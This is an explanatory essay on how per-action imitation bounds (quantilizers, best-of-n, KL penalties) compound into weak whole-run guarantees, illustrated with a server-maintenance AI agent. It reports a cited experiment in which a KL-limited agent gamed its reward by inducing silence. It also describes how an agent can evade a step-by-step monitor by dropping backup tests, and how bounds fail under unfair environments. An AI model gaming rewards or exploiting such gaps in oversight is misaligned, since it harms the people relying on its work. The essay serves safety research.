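# How a per-action imitation bound compounds over long runs

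## What a per-action bound is and what it is meant to guarantee

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task by copying someone who already does it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The person or policy being copied is the demonstrator, and the policy that acts in the demonstrator's place is the imitator. Imitation is appealing for safety partly because a close enough copy of a careful person should rarely cause a disaster the person would have avoided. A per-action bound is one way to define "close enough" exactly. In each situation, it caps the imitator's probability of taking any action at some multiple of the demonstrator's.

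Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and the agent learned the job by imitating the engineer who used to do it. The engineer is the demonstrator, with policy π_D, and the agent is the imitator, with policy π. Each action is a command, such as reading a log, restarting a service, or deleting a storage volume. An observation follows each action, such as the command's output or a new alert. The history, h, is everything that has happened before the current action. A run is a complete sequence of T actions and the observations that follow them, such as a month of work. An event is any set of possible runs, such as those in which the mail server restarts at least twice. The catastrophe is the event made up of all runs in which the company permanently loses its customers' data.

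The baseline probability, p_D, is the chance of that catastrophe if the engineer had acted throughout. For illustration, we assume it is one in a billion per run. This type of accident is a standard worry about long-running agents. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) lists deleting a production database among the irreversible harms that a single rare run can cause.

Most of these terms follow *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). Earlier theory assumed repeated episodes, but in this paper the world never restarts, and both the policies and the environment can depend on the whole history. The paper compares a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. An agent looking after the only copy of a company's data is in the second position.

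### The definition

The per-action bound is the promise that

π(a|h) ≤ e^ε π_D(a|h)

for every action a and every history h. The number ε is zero or more, and its unit is the nat, the unit of a natural logarithm of a ratio. For small values the factor e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.01 lets the agent take any action about 1% more often than the engineer. That is 1% of her own rate: a command she would choose 10% of the time, the agent may choose 10.1% of the time, and not 11%. An ε of 0.69 allows a doubling and an ε of 2.3 a tenfold increase. At ε = 0 the agent must match the engineer exactly, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 and none can fall short unless another goes over.

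If the engineer would never take some action in a given situation, the bound rules it out for the agent too, whatever ε is, because any multiple of zero is zero.

The bound has to hold for every history, including situations the agent may get into but the engineer hardly ever meets, such as a half-finished migration with two failed backups. So close agreement between the two on an average working day is not enough to establish the bound.

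It also matters that the probabilities on the right-hand side are the engineer's own, not those of a model of the engineer. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studied a related constraint, a cap on the KL divergence (an average measure of how far one distribution is from another). It found the cap unreliable for controlling an advanced agent when the reference was a Bayesian predictive model of a trusted policy rather than the trusted policy itself.

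### One side or two

The inequality above is one-sided. It limits what the agent does too often and puts no direct floor under what it does too seldom. A two-sided bound adds the floor:

π(a|h) ≥ e^(−ε) π_D(a|h).

The difference shows up in uncommon actions. Under a one-sided bound with ε = 0.01, the agent may drop any action that the engineer would take less than about 1% of the time and spread that probability over the other actions. If she does a trial restore of a backup once in two hundred times, the bound allows the agent never to do one.

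An upper bound alone is enough to keep unlikely disasters unlikely, including the many that come from something left undone. Leaving something undone means doing something else, and the bound caps the probability of that other action. Suppose the engineer checks the backup before a migration 99 times in 100. Her other choices together make up the remaining 1%, so at ε = 0.01 the agent can skip the check at most 1.01% of the time.

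The one-sided bound doesn't assure that rare good events will occur, such as an insight that saves a week's work. Cohen and colleagues note the same asymmetry in their own guarantee, where some events might happen only under the demonstrator but none can happen only under the imitator. Another reason to want a two-sided bound is that it permits tighter calculations over a long run.

### Why a ratio and not a difference

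A more familiar, additive guarantee limits the difference between any event's probability under the agent and its probability under the engineer to some small amount. If that amount is 0.001 per run, the catastrophe, with its baseline of one in a billion, could happen in about one run in a thousand, a million times the baseline. A guarantee that the agent multiplies the probability by at most 10 looks much laxer but permits the catastrophe in only one run in a hundred million.

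Suppose a company has a thousand such agents, each finishing one run a year. The additive guarantee would allow an average of one irrecoverable loss a year, while the factor-of-10 guarantee would allow an average of one every hundred thousand years.

For common events, the additive bound is stricter. If the engineer causes a brief outage in half of all runs, an additive error of 0.001 keeps the agent at 50.1% or below, while a factor of 10 gives an upper limit of 500% and so excludes nothing. Neither form is stricter in general, but the multiplicative one is stricter for rare events such as the catastrophe.

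Cohen and colleagues also object that earlier guarantees for imitators assume a bounded loss, meaning that there is a worst possible score. They argue that people already keep the chance of truly devastating events below even 1%, and that the rarer an event is under human control, the worse it may be. A rise from 1% to 2% should then worry us far less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%, although both are increases of about one percentage point. An event may have probability zero under the demonstrator for an arbitrarily good reason, and an additive allowance still lets the imitator cause it.

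An older result shows how hard it would be to rely on differences. Syed and Schapire (2010) proved that an imitator's average performance falls short of the demonstrator's by an amount that grows with the square root of the rate at which it mispredicts the demonstrator's actions. Ignoring constants, a gap as small as one in a billion would require a misprediction rate of about one in a billion billion.

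The company also can't settle this by testing the agent. After n runs without a loss, the usual 95% confidence limit on the probability of a loss is about 3/n, so supporting a figure of one in a hundred million would take about 300 million runs without a loss. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* is motivated by the same problem, that plain sampling from a model rarely produces the rare event. A bound derived from how the agent chooses its actions would avoid this problem, if such a bound were available.

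### The same factor limits every cost

So far the bad outcome either happens or does not. Real damage comes in degrees, and the bound extends to it directly. Consider one decision, and let c(a) be the average damage that follows action a, where damage is zero or more. Multiply both sides of the per-action bound by c(a), which keeps the inequality pointing the same way because c(a) is not negative, and add up over all the actions:

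Σ π(a|h) c(a) ≤ e^ε Σ π_D(a|h) c(a).

The left side is the agent's expected damage from that decision, and the right side is e^ε times the engineer's. If the engineer's choices at some point cost the company $5 on average in later repairs, the choices of an agent with ε = 0.69 cost it at most about $10 on average. The same bound applies to the probability of a catastrophe, which is the expected damage when damage is 1 if the catastrophe follows and 0 otherwise.

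The inequality holds for every non-negative cost c, including costs the company never thought of, so nobody has to specify c. This is most of the bound's attraction. The converse also holds. A guarantee that covers every such cost must cover one that falls only on a single action, and for that cost it reduces to the per-action bound. Protection against an unknown cost, with a fixed factor and no further assumptions, therefore requires a limit on the ratio.

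The guarantee requires costs to be non-negative. Suppose the engineer picks between two commands with equal probability, and one gains the company $1 million while the other loses it $1 million. Her average result is zero. An agent within 1% of her on each command can pick the bad one 50.5% of the time and lose $10,000 on average, which is more than any multiple of her average loss of zero. The agent's loss grows without limit as the stakes rise. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves this more generally. If the part of the designer's aims that nobody wrote down can be unboundedly good as well as unboundedly bad, no strategy other than an exact copy of the demonstrations has any guarantee. The per-action bound therefore protects against harm counted by itself, but much less against harm net of benefit. The company wants the first kind of protection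 for lost data.

### The world must not care who acts

The argument about costs used the same c(a) for the agent and the engineer, which relies on an assumption Cohen and colleagues call fairness. An environment is fair if what follows an action does not depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose that action or any earlier one. They also require the demonstrator to be fair, so its choices may depend on what happened earlier but not on who did it. They remark that without fairness, it is unclear what imitation accomplishes.

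An agent that imitates an engineer perfectly can still cause data loss more often than she would, if other people respond to its actions differently. Suppose the engineer issues a fatal deletion command in one run in a million. A colleague who sees her name on the request calls her and stops 999 out of 1,000 such mistakes, so the baseline probability of losing the data is one in a billion per run. The agent then takes over and copies her policy exactly (ε = 0). It issues the command at the same rate, but the request comes from a service account, so nobody calls. The probability of losing the data rises to one in a million, a thousand times the baseline.

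Fairness can fail in other ordinary ways. The agent's account may have wider permissions than that of the engineer it imitates. An outsider may start planting instructions in log files once he learns a language model reads them. The engineer may also check the morning's work more carefully when she knows the agent did it.

Speed is a less obvious case. The agent may issue its next command within a second, where the engineer would take a minute, and a background copying job may need that minute to finish. Treating the timing as part of the action makes the comparison fair again, because "delete now" and "delete in a minute" then count as different actions. But the bound then has to cover timing too, and an agent that always acts within a second violates it immediately if the engineer never acts that fast.

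### Where the idea came from

The use of a ratio to limit unknown harm goes back to Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page dates her first post on quantilizers to September 2015, and MIRI's *New paper* announced the workshop paper that followed. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take, ranks them by how useful they look, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit is 10 times (2.3 nats) for the top tenth and 100 times (4.6 nats) for the top hundredth. These values are large by the standards of imitation because a quantilizer is designed to allow a higher ratio in exchange for doing better than the people it draws on.

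Cohen, Hutter and Nanda applied the ratio to imitation, using an imitator that asks the demonstrator when it is unsure. Their forum announcement, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, gives the purpose as limiting what a mesa-optimizer (a process inside a trained model that pursues its own aims) could accomplish. If such a process can act only by making the imitator do things the demonstrator might well have done, it can accomplish little. These guarantees take the demonstrator as the standard of safety, so an imitator of a careless engineer can be equally careless and still satisfy the bound. Whether even a good imitator of humans would be safe at a high level of capability is disputed. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments for an extinction risk and reject them.

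Taylor described how small deviations add up in a post that predates quantilizers, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. She imagined a machine that makes burritos atom by atom, and measured its "bits of unnaturalness" by the logarithm of the largest ratio between the machine's distribution and the natural one (one bit is 0.69 nats). A single burrito might be only slightly unnatural, she observed, while a sequence of them is very unnatural. Similarly, the server agent's bound applies to each command, but the company wants a guarantee about the whole run. Over T commands, the permitted factors can multiply to as much as e^(Tε), and an agent that looks after servers for a month issues thousands of commands. The guarantee against losing the data therefore weakens as the run gets longer, even when ε is only 0.01.

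## Obtaining a per-action bound and checking that it holds

A per-action bound can come from the procedure that picks the agent's actions. Several common procedures start from a given distribution over actions and make some actions more likely, by at most a known factor. Suppose at first that this distribution is the engineer's own, π_D, so the company can sample what she might do in any situation. No company can really do this, but the assumption separates what these procedures guarantee from the harder question of how well anyone can model her.

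### Quantilizers

Taylor's q-quantilizer samples from the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability under π_D. Suppose a server is slow. The engineer would switch to a standby machine 4% of the time, restart the service 20% of the time and read more logs 76% of the time, and the score ranks the actions in that order, best first. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps all 4 percentage points for switching and 6 of the 20 for restarting. It divides both by 0.1 so that they add up to 100%, and the agent therefore switches machines 40% of the time and restarts the service 60% of the time.

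An action can contribute at most its whole probability, π_D(a|h), to the collection, and dividing by q multiplies this contribution by 1/q. So π(a|h) ≤ π_D(a|h)/q, and ε = ln(1/q). A quantilizer that keeps the top 99% has ε ≈ 0.01. In the example, switching machines reaches the limit of ten times the engineer's rate, while restarting rises to three times the engineer's rate. The bound limits only increases in probability, so reading the logs could fall from 76% to zero.

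Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score of all policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the demonstrator's for every non-negative cost function. A policy meets this condition exactly when it gives no action more than 1/q times that action's probability under π_D, which is a per-action bound. The quantilizer maximizes expected score within this bound by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as the bound allows, then the next, until the total reaches 1.

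A policy that always makes the same choice does badly by this standard. Carey points out that when actions form a continuum, each has probability zero under the demonstrator, so an agent that always picks one action can incur unlimited loss. This includes agents that choose by a weighted sum of usefulness and similarity to the demonstrator. Typed commands are discrete, but if the engineer's most common exact command in some situation has a probability of 5%, an agent that always issues it there does so 20 times as often as she does.

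### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models more often use best-of-n sampling, which draws n candidates, scores them and picks the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n candidates, and the probability that it is among them is at most n times its probability in a single draw. So the ratio is at most n, and ε = ln n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two actions tie:

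π(a|h) = F(a)^n − G(a)^n,

where F(a) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a, and G(a) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Take an action with probability one in a million that outranks everything else. With n = 10, the formula makes it 9.99996 times as likely. Rare actions with top scores therefore get almost the whole permitted increase, which is worrying if the score is wrong about them. A score that rewards free disk space might put deleting the customer database first. At the other end of the ranking, an action with probability 1% that scores below everything else falls to 0.01^10, so this bound is one-sided too.

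Best-of-n appears to change the distribution less when measured by the average log ratio than by the largest one. Beirami and colleagues proved that the average, which is the KL divergence from the original distribution, is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, an expression that earlier papers had treated as exact. For n = 10 this bound is 1.4 nats, while the largest log ratio can approach 2.3.

In best-of-n, drawing more candidates also loosens the bound. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid this by drawing N candidates and choosing at random from the top N/M, rounded up. The ratio then stays at or below M however large N is. For example, with 1,000 draws and M = 10, the agent chooses from the top 100, so each candidate has at most a 1% chance of selection. An action with probability p appears 1,000p times on average, so the agent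 takes it with probability at most 10p. This is effectively a quantilizer with q = 1/M, and it needs only samples and a score, not a list of every possible action.

Even best-of-2 has an ε of 0.69. A company that wants an ε of 0.01 can use best-of-2 on a random 1% of decisions and a single draw on the rest. Every action is then between 0.99 and 1.01 times as likely as under the engineer. The lower limit holds because 99% of decisions come straight from her distribution, and it makes the bound two-sided.

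### Truncation, clipping and penalties

Nucleus sampling, a standard way to generate text, keeps just enough of the most probable options to reach a threshold of total probability, discards the rest and rescales. If the threshold is 0.95, rescaling multiplies the probability of each remaining option by at most 1/0.95, or 1.053, which gives ε = 0.051. The bound is one-sided because the probabilities of the discarded options drop to zero. Language models usually apply the cut to each token (a word or piece of a word), so this ε covers one token, not a whole command.

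Clipping instead starts from any policy and lowers each action probability that exceeds e^ε π_D(a|h) to that limit, for whatever ε the company chooses. The probability removed must then go to actions that are still below their limits. Suppose the engineer reads logs 90% of the time, restarts the service 9.9% of the time and deletes a volume 0.1% of the time, while the policy to be clipped gives these actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the permitted factor is 2, clipping leaves 50%, 19.8% and 0.2%, or 70% in total. Dividing everything by 0.7 would raise deletion to 0.29%, over its limit of 0.2%. The remaining 30% must go to reading logs, the only action still below its limit. Clipping can also impose a lower limit in the same way, which makes it two-sided.

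A bound also follows, in theory, from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a common way to fine-tune language models. The training maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. Beirami and colleagues and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) both state that the optimal policy is proportional to the reference policy times e^(r/β), where r is the reward. If r lies between 0 and R, that multiplier lies between 1 and e^(R/β), and so does the normalising constant it is divided by. The ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's therefore lies between e^(−R/β) and e^(R/β), a two-sided bound with ε = R/β. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, ε is 10 nats, or a factor of about 22,000.

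This last bound holds only for the exact optimum, which real training does not reach. Cohen and colleagues, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, had trouble even choosing β. Once their agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything.

| Procedure | Largest ratio | ε, in nats | Sides |
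|---|---|---|---|
| q-quantilizer | 1/q | ln(1/q), or 2.3 for the top tenth | one |
| Best-of-n | n | ln n, or 2.3 for n = 10 | one |
| Nucleus sampling, share 0.95 | 1.053 | 0.051 per token | one |
| Clipping | e^ε | any chosen value | one or two |
| KL penalty, exact optimum | e^(R/β) | R/β | two |

### Why ordinary training gives no bound

Developers usually train an imitator on a record of the demonstrator's decisions by minimising log loss. The loss for each decision is −ln π(a|h), where π(a|h) is the probability that the imitator assigns to the demonstrator's action a in situation h. The average loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator, averaged over the situations in the record. The per-action bound concerns the worst action in every situation, which can be very bad even when the average divergence is very small.

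Suppose that in some situation the engineer would delete the live database once in a billion times and the trained agent would do it once in ten thousand times, with the probabilities of all other actions scaled down in proportion. The KL divergence is about 0.0001 nats, which looks like an excellent fit. But the agent's probability of deleting the database is 100,000 times the engineer's, a log ratio of 11.5 nats. If the engineer would never delete the database, the divergence is still about 0.0001 nats, but the ratio is infinite. The divergence stays small in both cases because it weights each action's log ratio by how often the engineer takes that action.

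The company could not confirm even the 0.0001 from its training results, because the measured loss includes an unknown amount of the engineer's own unpredictability. The training loss also doesn't cover situations missing from the record.

Theoretical guarantees for this kind of training don't provide a per-action bound. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses behaviour cloning, the plain supervised form of imitation, and assumes a minimum action probability to control the KL divergence. This minimum keeps the loss finite when the demonstrator does something unexpected, but it also makes the imitator give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, which a per-action bound forbids. Sriraman and Block doubt that a uniform limit on the ratio holds for reasonable target policies outside tasks scored simply as right or wrong, because modern language models write such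 long responses.

Training on selected demonstrations has the same weakness. Carey built quantilizers by keeping the best-scoring recorded runs of three simulated tasks and training networks to imitate them. He notes that the guarantee can fail because the networks are trained only on samples from the demonstrator's distribution and because they only approximate the quantilizer. His quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. They did best at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, where it gave none. Three tasks are too few to say much about quantilizers in general, but the results give no reason to assume that a trained network satisfies the 1/q bound.

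### The engineer or a model of her

In practice, a company that wants to use a quantilizer or best-of-n has to draw the candidates from a model of the engineer, so the ε in the table compares the agent with the model rather than with the engineer. The two ratios multiply. If the agent takes no action more than 10 times as often as the model, and the model takes none more than twice as often as the engineer, then the agent takes no action more than 20 times as often as she does. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee the factor of 2.

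Bounds on two KL divergences don't even give a bound on a third. Cohen and colleagues proved that a trusted policy and a new policy can both be arbitrarily close to the same model while the divergence from the new policy to the trusted one is infinite. In their example, as in the database deletion, the trusted policy never takes a certain action that the model and the new policy both take occasionally.

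Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner, a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter programs. For every hypothesis about how the engineer behaves, another makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the first alert in a new format, and predicts reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. Data from before the alert can't distinguish the two, so the second has less weight only because its program is longer, say by Δ bits. When the alert comes, the imitator therefore assigns at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability to the reward-seeking behaviour, even if the engineer would never behave that way. A reinforcement learning agent can then adopt that behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of only about Δ bits.

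More training data hardly helps. As data accumulates, simple events that had never happened occur, which makes Δ larger, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Replacing the KL divergence with a ratio would not help either. An agent that adopts the reward-seeking behaviour exceeds the imitator's probability for it by a factor of at most 2^Δ, so a limit on the ratio of the agent's probability to the imitator's permits the behaviour whenever the limit allows a factor of 2^Δ over the rest of the run.

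In another experiment, an agent played a teacher in a chat with a student played by Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, and its design kept its total KL divergence from Mixtral's own behaviour within 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing and have the student say nothing back, since an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its allowed divergence early on to reach this mutual silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated unmodified Mixtral above the 10-nat agents about 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents about 89% of the time.

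A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly responded to a student's remarks with silence. They concluded that the agent had probably moved more than 10 nats from real human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model. They based this on judgement rather than measurement, and the failure was mild. The experiment also didn't test the whole theorem, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being rewarding. But it does show that an agent can exploit the probability a model assigns to simple behaviour that is very rare in people.

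As a remedy, they propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the true demonstrator does. They know of no practical way to build one at the scale of a language model.

### What testing can show

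Testing can reveal that a bound is false. Suppose the engineer would issue a particular command once in a million times in a given situation, and the company wants to know whether the agent issues it ten times as often. The company can draw about 630,000 actions from the agent in that situation and raise an alarm if the command comes up three or more times. At the engineer's rate, the command would come up 0.63 times on average and trigger the alarm less than 3% of the time, while at ten times her rate it would come up 6.3 times on average and trigger the alarm 95% of the time. Checking ε = 0.01 requires detecting a 1% increase in how often the command is issued, which would take about a hundred billion draws.

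These figures take the engineer's rate as known. Establishing it from her records would take millions of her decisions in that same situation.

If the agent is a language model, the company can often read the probability of a given command without sampling. For best-of-n, the exact ratio depends on how the command's score ranks among the alternatives. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates that ratio from samples of the reference model, though the simplest estimate is generally biased when samples are limited. For behaviour that many different commands can produce, a tester can alter the agent so that the behaviour becomes common, then weight each occurrence by the ratio of its probability under the original agent to its probability under the altered one. This can reduce the number of draws needed from millions to thousands, but it helps only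 with the agent's side of the inequality, because the tester can't alter the engineer.

Sampling cannot certify the bound for all histories. With 20 possible commands at each step, there are about 10^65 sequences of 50 commands, before counting the observations. Whatever finite set of histories the company tests, some other policy behaves identically on all of them and breaks the bound elsewhere, perhaps only when a particular line appears in a log file. By the 3/n limit, a million randomly chosen histories without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to about three in a million, weighted by how often the tests produce each history. If the agent destroys the data in one history in a million, which is a thousand times the engineer's baseline of one in a billion, the test would miss it 37% of the time.

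An argument that covers every history has to be based on the code that selects the action. For example, a reviewer can confirm from the code that a best-of-10 sampler always draws ten candidates. The reviewer should also look for less obvious steps that increase the factor. Suppose the software rejects 20% of candidates as badly formatted and redraws until one passes. Each acceptable action then becomes 1.25 times as likely in every draw, so the limit rises from 10 to 12.5.

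## Multiplying the bound over a whole run

Suppose the reviewer has confirmed that the server agent satisfies a per-action bound. A short derivation turns this limit on each command into a limit on the whole run.

### The derivation

A run is a sequence a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, ..., a_T, o_T, where a_t is the command at step t and o_t is the observation that follows it. The history before a_t is h_t. The environment, meaning the servers and everyone else who affects them, produces o_t with probability μ(o_t|h_t, a_t). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda build the probability of a run from a policy and an environment in this way.

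If the engineer acts throughout, the probability of a particular run is the product of one action term and one observation term per step:

P_D(run) = π_D(a_1|h_1) μ(o_1|h_1, a_1) × … × π_D(a_T|h_T) μ(o_T|h_T, a_T).

For the agent, π replaces π_D. The observation terms stay the same, because in a fair environment it makes no difference who issued the commands. Dividing the agent's probability by the engineer's therefore cancels all of them:

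P_π(run) / P_D(run) = [π(a_1|h_1) / π_D(a_1|h_1)] × … × [π(a_T|h_T) / π_D(a_T|h_T)].

Each of the T ratios on the right is at most e^ε, so their product is at most e^(Tε). The whole-run factor is the largest value of this product over all possible runs.

If P_D(run) is zero, we can't divide by it, but P_π(run) ≤ e^(Tε) P_D(run) still holds. Such a run contains either an observation that the environment never produces or a command that the engineer would never issue, and under the per-action bound, the agent would never issue that command either.

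The catastrophe is a set of runs. Adding up the inequality over every run in the set gives

P_π(catastrophe) ≤ e^(Tε) p_D.

The same argument works for any other event. It also works for any non-negative cost that depends on the whole run, so the agent's expected damage over a month is at most e^(Tε) times the engineer's.

With ε = 0.01, the factor after 100 commands is e, or about 2.7. After 1,000 commands it is about 22,000.

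If the limit differs from step to step, with ε_t at step t, the factors multiply to e raised to the sum of the ε_t. Suppose an agent uses best-of-2 sampling for 10 important decisions and has ε = 0.001 for the other 990 steps. The 10 decisions contribute a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and the other 990 steps together a factor of 2.7. The total exponent is 7.9 nats. If ε_t also depends on the history, the exponent is the largest sum along any possible run.

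### When an assumption fails slightly

The derivation can be used to calculate how much a breach of fairness weakens the bound. In the earlier example of the colleague who calls the engineer but not the agent, the observation "nobody calls" has probability 0.001 after the engineer's fatal request and 1 after the agent's. The two terms therefore leave a factor of 1,000 instead of canceling, which adds 6.9 nats to the exponent. If observation probabilities could differ between the engineer and the agent by a factor of up to e^δ at every step, the exponent would be T(ε + δ).

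The per-action bound may also fail in a few histories that nobody tested. Until the run first reaches one of them, every ratio is still at most e^ε, so the agent reaches one with at most e^(Tε) times the engineer's probability of doing so. After that, anything could happen. The limit on the probability of catastrophe becomes

e^(Tε) × (p_D + b),

where b is the probability that the engineer would reach such a history at some point in the run. Suppose b is one in a million and the agent issues 690 commands at ε = 0.01. The factor is about 1,000, so the limit is about one in a thousand, almost all of it due to b. Without the untested histories, it would be about one in a million. A company that relies on a baseline of one in a billion therefore needs the per-action bound to hold even in situations that the engineer would meet about once in a billion runs.

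### How far the bound reaches

The limit stays below a target probability x as long as T is less than ln(x/p_D)/ε. The table gives the longest run that meets this condition when p_D is one in a billion.

| ε per action | Below 10^-8 | Below 10^-6 | Below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (best-of-2) | 3 steps | 9 steps | 29 steps |
| 0.1 | 23 steps | 69 steps | 207 steps |
| 0.01 | 230 steps | 690 steps | 2,072 steps |
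| 0.001 | 2,302 steps | 6,907 steps | 20,723 steps |

The bound is vacuous one step beyond the last column, but it weakens gradually before that. At ε = 0.01, it weakens by a factor of ten every 230 steps. For an agent that chooses the best of 10 candidates, the bound weakens by a factor of ten at every step and is vacuous after nine steps.

Reducing ε helps much more than starting from a safer engineer. Dividing ε by ten makes the permitted run ten times as long. Making the engineer a thousand times safer, with a baseline of one in a trillion, would raise the last entry for ε = 0.01 only from 2,072 to 2,763 steps.

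The table keeps the baseline risk at one in a billion for every run length, although an engineer who works longer has more chances to lose the data. If her risk instead grew in proportion to the number of commands, at one in a billion per 1,000, the bound at ε = 0.01 would become vacuous slightly sooner, after about 2,000 commands instead of 2,072.

We can lower the bound slightly, because commands issued after the data is gone can't affect whether it is lost. A loss at step k therefore involves a factor of only e^(kε). If the engineer's risk is spread evenly over 1,000 commands and ε is 0.01, averaging these factors gives about 2,200 instead of 22,000. The exponent falls from 10 to about 7.7, but the factor still grows exponentially with the length of the run.

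Additive guarantees for imitators grow more slowly with the length of the run. As Cohen and colleagues recount, Ross and Bagnell (2010) considered an imitator that mispredicts the demonstrator's actions at rate δ in the situations the demonstrator meets. When it acts for itself over a run of T actions, its error can be as large as T²δ, because an early mistake can lead it into situations where its training doesn't help. Ross and Bagnell's improved training method reduces this to Tδ in environments that allow approximate recovery from mistakes.

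With δ at one in a million and 690 steps, T²δ is 0.48 and Tδ is about 0.0007. Both are far above the one in a million that the ratio bound gives at ε = 0.01. By 3,000 steps the ratio bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out, while Tδ is only 0.003. But 0.003 is still three million times the baseline, so Tδ is too loose to guarantee that very rare events stay rare.

### An agent that reaches the limit

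For a one-sided bound, no proof can in general give anything smaller than e^(Tε).

Suppose the company's backup has silently failed, and the main disk will fail after 200 more commands. At each step, the engineer has a 10% chance of testing the backup, which would reveal the fault in time to fix it. The company loses its data only if she never tests the backup, which has a probability of 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion.

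Now suppose the agent is a quantilizer that keeps the top 90% of the engineer's actions at each step. Its score rewards finishing tasks quickly, so testing the backup always ranks last. The quantilizer discards exactly those tests, which raises the probability of doing something else from 90% to 100%, a factor of 1.11 (ε = 0.105). The agent never tests the backup, so the loss is certain.

The permitted factor over 200 steps is (1/0.9)^200, or about 1.4 billion. Multiplying it by the baseline of 7 in 10 billion gives exactly 1, so the agent just reaches the limit.

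A much smaller ε only makes this take longer. With ε = 0.01, the agent may drop a backup test that the engineer runs just under 1% of the time. It would then go 2,072 commands without a test in every run, while she would do so in about one run in a billion. A similar example exists for every ε and every T, so any better formula has to use information besides ε, T and p_D. A two-sided bound provides such information and permits a smaller exponent, because it requires the agent to keep testing almost as often as the engineer does.

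A monitor that checks one command at a time would find nothing wrong with this agent, since the engineer probably wouldn't test the backup at any one step either. Checking the whole log could reveal the problem much sooner, because the engineer would go 44 commands without a test less than 1% of the time.

Nucleus sampling has the same effect in ordinary text generation. At a threshold of 0.95, its 0.051 nats per token add up to 51 nats over 1,000 tokens, or a factor of about 2 × 10^22. If the discarded options make up exactly 5% of the probability at every token, the original model would avoid them for 1,000 tokens about 5 times in 10^23, while the truncated model always avoids them. The factor reaches a billion after 405 tokens, which is a few paragraphs of text.

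In practice the discarded share is often smaller, because one option may have a probability of 99%, in which case nucleus sampling discards at most 1%. If the average log factor were 0.02 per token, 1,000 tokens would still give 20 nats, a factor of nearly 500 million.

A huge whole-run factor means that the per-action bound alone no longer rules out a disaster. It doesn't show that the agent is dangerous, because avoiding improbable tokens is usually harmless, and developers truncate because it tends to improve the text. The agent reaches the limit only if the disaster is linked at step after step to the actions the agent favours, as it was with the backup tests.

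### Good actions and good policies

Quantilizers illustrate compounding because a designer can apply them to each action or to the agent's whole policy. On LessWrong, Alex Altair asked why quantilizers don't cut off the upper end of the distribution too, since it contains the highest-scoring and perhaps most dangerous actions. A commenter agreed that this could prevent some problems in a single decision, but pointed out that a hundred actions in a row, each at the 99th percentile of human actions, do not make a policy at the 99th percentile of human policies. Such a sequence soon takes the agent somewhere no human would have gone, and the quantilizer's guarantee no longer applies.

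Suppose the engineer has to move ten databases. For each one, she is equally likely to use a quick method or a thorough one, and the score is the number of times the quick method is used. A quantilizer that picks from the top half at each step uses the quick method all ten times, which the engineer would do in one run out of 1,024 on average.

If a quantilizer is instead applied to the whole job, it ranks complete plans for all ten moves and picks at random from the top half. It uses the quick method 6.2 times on average, compared with 5 for the engineer, and uses it all ten times in only one of every 512 runs. No plan is more than twice as likely as it would be if the engineer did the job. With a hundred databases, the limit on this increase would still be a factor of 2, compared with 2^100, or about 10^30, for step-by-step selection.

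The whole-job version is safer because it does less. It saves little time compared with the engineer, and it requires predicting, before the work begins, how each complete plan would turn out. When observations matter, each plan must also specify what to do after every possible observation, which makes it a whole policy. Ranking such policies for a month of server work would be far harder than ranking options for the next command.

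A more basic difficulty, according to the same reply, is that people may want an AI system to do something humans would be very unlikely to achieve, such as curing cancer, which a system restricted to likely human policies can't do. Choosing each action separately lets the system go further but loses the guarantee for the whole run. The reply suggested that moderation in each action might still bring some benefit, though nobody yet understands what that benefit would be.

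The per-action factor doesn't always compound when actions are selected one at a time. If each decision causes separate damage and has no effect on later decisions, the expected total damage is the sum of the expected damages. Each of these is at most e^ε times the demonstrator's, so the expected total is at most e^ε times the demonstrator's total, however many decisions there are. Taylor considered independent decisions of this kind in her work on quantilizers.

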